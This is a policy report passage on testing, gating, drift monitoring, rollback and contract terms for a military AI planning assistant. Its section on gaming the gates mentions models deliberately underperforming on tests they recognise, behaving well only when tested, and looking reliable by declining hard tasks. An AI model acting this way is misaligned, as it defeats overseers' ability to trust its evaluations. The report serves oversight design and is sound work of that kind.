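For the replay, testers restore each database to the moment when the staff had to decide, so that the assistant can't access information about what happened next. A commercial model's training data may include news reports about a past operation, so the cases should come from unpublished records or from operations that took place after its training ended. Testers should also try a simple rule, such as "use the nearest open port", on the same cases, because the headquarters doesn't need an agent for this job if the rule does as well.

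When the assistant runs alongside the staff, planners never see its work. If its plan differs from theirs, a panel grades both plans without knowing which is which, because the staff may be wrong. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on updating robots and similar systems, uses the same arrangement for new versions. The new version receives the same live data as the old one but controls nothing, and testers measure how far the two versions' outputs diverge.

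Exercises come next, to show how officers react to the advice. Catching 90 of 100 planted errors is a demanding standard, given that Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. If the staff can't meet it, the headquarters should change the display or cut the workload before the system goes live. Testers should also count how often the staff reject good advice. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Pentagon research programme in which test pilots often overrode an autonomous aircraft too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

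Once the assistant can act, each type of action needs written conditions. For example, it may reserve fuel only if the depot has enough and an officer has seen a preview and approved it. Afterwards, the software checks that the depot's records match the reservation, and the officer must have a way to cancel. But cancelling may not undo the harm. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an agent's old configuration does not reverse what it has already done to other systems. If the assistant wrongly reserves a berth and another ship diverts, cancelling the reservation won't bring that ship back. The daily cap should therefore reflect how much disruption the headquarters could fix by other means.

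Someone independent has to judge the evidence at each gate. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent should never be able to approve its own evidence or promotion. The same restriction should apply to the supplier and the programme office, since both benefit if the assistant advances. Passing every gate for supply work would not permit the assistant to recommend targets, a task that would need its own cases and definition of failure.

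### How many clean runs are enough?

If a system completes *n* independent test runs without a failure, as in the earlier test of 299 cases, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This bound comes from solving *(1 − p)^n = 0.05*, where *p* is the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p ≈ 3/n* when *p* is small. At the same confidence level, 300 clean runs put the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%.

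The number of test runs needed grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. If engineers could prove mathematically that the software handles 90% of cases correctly, testers would need to sample only the other 10%, and could support the same claim with a tenth as many runs.

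A gate that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs is ten times better than a 1% limit requires, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. Testers can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows a failure or two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI control policies, points out that each observed failure raises the number of runs needed. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, one failure is acceptable in 473 runs and two in 628. In the 473-run test, the same agent has about an 8% chance of being rejected. Testers have to set the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before they start, because otherwise they could keep testing until the result looked acceptable.

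Hard test cases can provide evidence much faster than ordinary prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a hypothetical test that elicits a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. Passing it once multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If an unsafe model fails on one ordinary prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000, a model would have to pass about 4,400 in a row to provide as much evidence.

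Hard cases for the planning assistant might include a port with two names or a depot that closed yesterday. They help testers find weaknesses, but failure rates on them do not predict how often the assistant will fail on a normal day. The replay set therefore needs both hard and ordinary cases, and testers should report the results for each separately.

### A new model every 30 days

If the headquarters used Hegseth's 30-day rule to replace the assistant's model every 30 days, each model would be in use for about 21 working days.

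| | Limit of 1% (300 runs) | Limit of 0.1% (3,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed at 20 revisions per working day | 15 working days | 150 working days, or about seven months |
| Share of one model's time in service | About 70% | About seven times as long as it lasts |
| Runs per year if the model stays the same | 300 | 3,000 |
| Runs per year if the model changes every 30 days | 3,600 | 36,000 |
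| Expert marking per year with monthly changes, at 20 minutes per run | 1,200 hours | 12,000 hours |

At the 1% limit, the headquarters could finish the test and then use the model for six working days before replacing it. At the 0.1% limit, it would need about seven full-time experts to mark 36,000 runs a year for one agent doing one job.

Replay is less of a problem, because computers can run 300 old cases overnight. To save marking time, testers can give the old and new models the same cases and mark only the plans that differ in important ways. If the plans differ in one case in five, marking takes 20 hours instead of 100. But live testing can't go faster than events at sea, and a new model may change how often officers notice its mistakes.

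The easiest solution is to keep one model longer, as the 30-day rule seems to allow. The headquarters could try each new model in replay and switch when the improvement justifies testing again, perhaps once a year.

### Why a changing agent strains the rule

Even if the model stays the same, 300 revisions are rarely 300 independent trials. Twenty revisions on one day may all depend on the same storm and the same port report. In the worst case, each day counts as one trial, so 300 revisions over 15 days give only 15 trials, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 18%. The stage beside the staff therefore lasts two months, although the headquarters could reach 300 revisions in three weeks. Even two months gives only about 40 trials in the worst case, so testers should also pick cases with different causes.

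The rule also assumes that the agent doesn't change between runs, but the assistant's memory grows with every revision. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* advises testers to treat each version produced by learning as a new candidate, unless developers have separately justified a way for the agent to learn in use. If testers applied this strictly to memory, they would restart the count after each revision, and the assistant would never get past one clean run.

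A workable compromise is to start every replay from the same saved memory, then repeat the set with memories that are one, two and three months old. Steady results would give some reason to trust the assistant for about three months of use. They would provide little evidence about the fourth month, so the approval needs an expiry date.

### Keeping the evidence current

Courtney suggests quarterly test reviews for the Pentagon's pace-setting AI projects and yearly updates to the assurance case of every fielded AI system. The Federation of American Scientists notes that experts haven't agreed on how often to retest a fielded model. For the planning assistant, approval could last 90 days or 5,000 revisions, whichever comes first. In peacetime it would last the full 90 days, but in a war with 200 revisions a day it would expire after 25. An earlier retest is sensible in wartime because the original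 tests would be a weaker guide to how the assistant performs in those conditions. To renew the approval, testers would rerun the sealed replay cases and check a sample of recent work.

Medical regulators have a useful way to handle planned updates. The US Food and Drug Administration set it out in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, its final guidance of August 2025. A company describes the changes it expects to make to an AI device, how it will test them and what effects they may have, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). If the regulator accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

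At least one company has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the device's original accuracy targets on a locked set of cases from patients whose data the developers had not used in retraining. It also had to perform no worse than the old version for particular patient groups.

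A plan for the assistant could allow a newer model from the same supplier after it has handled 300 replay cases without error and run alongside the staff for a month. It could also allow a new weather database after a shorter test. It would not cover another supplier's model, a new tool or a new sub-agent.

Medical change plans, however, cover only changes that companies can foresee, and makers of innovative AI often can't foresee theirs, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, a paper on European rules. *AEGIS* adds that companies generally lock medical AI once it is on the market, and that regulators have no systematic response when its performance drifts. Change plans are therefore much less useful when an agent's memory changes every day than when it gets a new model.

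To monitor the assistant's memory, the headquarters can compare the live assistant each week with a frozen copy of the approved version. Comparing it only with the previous week's version is easier but less safe because, as Richard and colleagues warn, a baseline that keeps updating can hide a slow decline.

Suppose the two normally disagree on four of 100 cases. If ten disagreements trigger a review, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every three years if the cases are independent. If the true disagreement rate rose to 12%, it would probably trigger a review within two weeks. A panel would then check which of the two was right.

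Such a review could lead to re-accreditation, in which the assistant must be approved again. Richard and colleagues would trigger this when the assistant's behaviour changes, an idea they borrow from aviation and nuclear power. They would also reopen approval when the roster of agents changes. But not every change should invalidate all earlier tests. If the assistant gets a new weather database, earlier tests of how it chooses ports in a storm are no longer useful, but tests of whether it can send orders still are.

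Nobody yet knows how much change should trigger a review, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. The figure of ten disagreements here is only a starting point, and the headquarters would have to adjust it after seeing how much the assistant normally varies.

### Stepping back without switching everything off

*Governed Capability Evolution* distinguishes between removing a new version immediately, returning it to testing, and restricting it to lower-risk settings. If the assistant opens a forbidden database, the headquarters should remove it immediately. If its behaviour changes for no clear reason, it can return to testing alongside the staff. If it does badly at one port, staff can plan for that port themselves and keep using the assistant elsewhere.

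*Soei* (2026) proposes making such demotions automatic for coding agents. An agent earns one of five levels of autonomy for each type of task and loses that level when its errors exceed a set limit, for instance after a bad model upgrade. This removes the temptation to explain away a poor result. In a headquarters, however, losing the assistant during an attack could do more harm than its errors. An automatic trigger could instead stop the assistant's actions immediately but leave its advice available for 24 hours, with a clear warning, while an officer decides what to do.

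When the headquarters restores an old version of the assistant, it must also decide which memory to use. Keeping the recent memory may carry the fault over, while restoring an earlier one loses what the assistant has learned since. The headquarters should therefore save the memory at every gate and keep a separate list of officers' corrections, so that it can put the right ones back.

### Contract terms that make a pause usable

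The Pentagon already has rules on some of the necessary contract terms. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, tells testers to help shape contracts so that they get access to the developer's computing environment, training data and trained models. A company that sells one commercial model to the whole market will probably refuse to hand over all of that. The headquarters could instead settle for a fixed version with known settings and permission to attack it in a sealed environment.

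Testers have to ask for this before the company signs the contract, because the headquarters has little bargaining power afterwards. GAO also wants testers to contribute to acquisition strategies. The Pentagon agreed, but as of March 2026 it was still planning to revise its policies.

**Logs.** Cipher Brief columnist Joey Gagnard advises buyers to reject suppliers whose "proprietary reasoning" is hard to audit, and wants the software to record why it chose one course of action over another. This is good advice, but the same model generates the agent's explanation, which may leave out what influenced the choice. The contract should also require a record of each database query, result and action, and let the government keep those records after the contract ends.

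A supplier can change an agent's behaviour without replacing the model, for example by altering its safety filters or standing instructions. The contract could require the supplier to give 60 days' notice of any such change and to keep the approved version available for at least a year. Without the second requirement, the approved version would stop working when the supplier retired its model, and the headquarters would have nothing to go back to. Staff should practise switching back every few months, since an old version may no longer connect to newer databases.

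Courtney proposes an "AI bill of materials" that would accompany every system. It would list the models inside, including any from other companies, along with their training history, licences, software components and security test results. Such a list would have shortened contractors' search for Claude.

It would also show whether a second supplier is a real alternative. Richard and colleagues warn that agents built on the same one or two models can fail together for the same reason. If two competing planning assistants run on the same model, buying both provides little protection against a fault in that model. The backup should run on a different model and take the same replay test every quarter, so that staff know what they would be switching to.

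Payment terms can also discourage pauses. According to Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, the fiscal 2026 defence act introduced consumption-based pricing. A supplier paid this way loses income when a headquarters stops using its agent, so it has a reason to argue against a pause. Under a fixed subscription, the headquarters keeps paying during a pause, which may make its officers reluctant to stop using the agent. A small standby fee could pay the supplier to keep the approved version ready. The contract should also state that a safety pause is not a breach.

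The headquarters has to provide the manual fallback itself, because no supplier can. It has to keep enough planners to handle a normal day's 20 revisions, and test this on its monthly day without the assistant. If the planners manage only 12, the headquarters needs more people or a list of revisions that can wait. The contract can require the assistant to save its current plans in a form that staff can read without it.

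### Benchmarks before and after purchase

The Federation of American Scientists proposes mission benchmarks that suppliers would run before the Pentagon awards a contract. The Pentagon's own specialists would also attack the products to test them. A central repository would keep the results so that buyers could compare versions over time and see how models behave when combined.

The memo would continue the benchmarks after deployment and measure how well people and AI work together. For the planning assistant, a shared repository of test cases could save each headquarters from writing its own 300. But a widely shared test is easier for suppliers to learn, so each headquarters would still need some secret cases from its own region.

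Courtney would match the amount of testing to the risk. Chatbots and administrative tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. Software that supports missions, such as logistics tools, would get a 15-day review if another military service had already certified it. Targeting and other safety-critical systems would need a full assurance case. At present, a model that passes one service's tests has to be tested from scratch in the next, even for a very similar job.

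These tiers would reduce duplicate work, but they sort systems by purpose, which can change. The planning assistant would presumably get the 15-day review if it were used for supply plans. If an officer later asked it for strike options, it should move to the top tier, even though the software is the same. The software should therefore block tasks outside the tier that testers approved, as staff may not notice when a task falls outside it.

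### An emergency route

If war breaks out while the assistant is still in exercises, it may offer much more benefit each week than before. The commander could then reasonably want to use it before it passes the remaining tests. If there is no official way to request early use, the staff might use it anyway and keep no record.

An emergency permission could cover one task, such as live supply advice, for 14 days. A named senior official outside the programme would sign a short statement of what evidence is missing, what harm could follow and why waiting would be worse. Richard and colleagues similarly recommend that someone take responsibility for the uncertainty that tests cannot remove, and that any acceptance of that risk be time-limited. The permission would waive only the tests that take time. Logs, access limits and a working way to switch back can be ready within hours, so the assistant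 should have them even in an emergency.

To renew the permission, the official would need the logs from the first 14 days and a count of the errors people found. Otherwise the assistant would return to exercises. The danger is that every request will be treated as an emergency and officials will sign routinely. The Pentagon could watch for this by reporting to Congress how many agents are running on emergency permissions. If half the agents are, either the normal process is too slow or commanders are avoiding it.

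### How people could game the gates

A supplier could do well at replay if the programme office chose easy cases or had used the same ones before. *DoD Manual 5000.101* addresses this by requiring independent test data that developers never see. Testers should also draw the cases at random and retire any that leak.

When the assistant runs beside the staff, the simplest way to game the test is to repeat it after a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but about a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. The programme office could also discard an unfavourable run by attributing it to a network fault. Every run that starts should therefore count, and testers should record failed attempts where the official who decides at the gate will see them.

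Exercise organisers can make the assistant look reliable by telling the staff when to expect planted errors, or by asking the opposing team to hold back. In live work, the assistant may look reliable because it declines the hardest revisions, or because officers fix its mistakes without reporting them. They have a reason not to report them if heavy use protects the assistant's funding. Testers can count the refusals and compare the assistant's drafts with the plans the headquarters finally used. Once the assistant can act, someone could split a large fuel reservation into ten small ones, so the cap applies to the daily total.

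The model might also behave differently when it is being tested. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. If a model can also behave well whenever it detects a test, 300 clean runs may all have that same cause and be much weaker evidence than 300 independent results. Running the model alongside staff on live data helps, because the work looks the same as real use.

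Enemies could try to exploit the triggers. If they learned that ten disagreements suspend the assistant, they might plant false port reports to cause a suspension just before an attack. The headquarters should keep its thresholds secret, as Richard and colleagues advise. The manual fallback would also limit what an enemy could gain from a suspension.

### What it would cost and what already exists

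Courtney gives no cost estimate and acknowledges this as a limitation. The Federation of American Scientists asks for $10 million on top of an existing $10 million testing and research budget. It says benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions, so the increase might pay for only a few thorough evaluations. A headquarters would also have to pay for the second supplier and for planners whose work the assistant could otherwise do.

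The stages may add little or no delay if the headquarters runs them while it seeks authorization to operate. With two weeks for replay, two months beside the staff and three months of exercises, the assistant would start live supply work after about five and a half months. Courtney reports that authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer. The assistant would then be useful during its seven months of live advice, while the headquarters gathered the evidence for letting it take limited actions.

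A shortage of people may be harder to solve. Negotiating the terms described here takes experienced staff, and *Agentic Warfare* reports that more than 3,000 contracting officers and related staff left the Pentagon in 18 months. The paper also calls for more independent testing capacity. Scale AI has worked with the Pentagon on AI testing and could benefit from an expansion, but buyers need testers who don't work for the supplier.

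Pentagon documents already contain much of the design for stages and pauses. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires programme managers to set criteria for retesting after fielding, and requires test plans to include monitoring for changes that call for it. It also tells testers to support ways to return to earlier versions or safer modes. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems backs continuous testing, safeguards that operate while a system runs, and certification for particular tasks. Tradewinds' *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist on a Pentagon buying site, covers plans for rolling out updates and for reassessing a system after drift or new functions. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework for building assurance cases for Pentagon AI from specific claims.

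Army Cyber Command already trains agents in steps, but has published no pass marks. No public trial has tested frozen copies, behaviour triggers or retests after a roster change in a command post, and much of the work behind them consists of recent research proposals. Testers could try them with the planning assistant's supply work, where a false alarm would take up an afternoon of the staff's time.

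The manual excludes generative AI, including language models, so its requirements don't currently apply to the assistant. The Pentagon intends to extend it to generative AI when test methods mature. But some of the requirements, such as secret test cases, rules for when to retest and a way to return to the previous version, don't depend on the type of AI, so the Pentagon could apply them to agents now.
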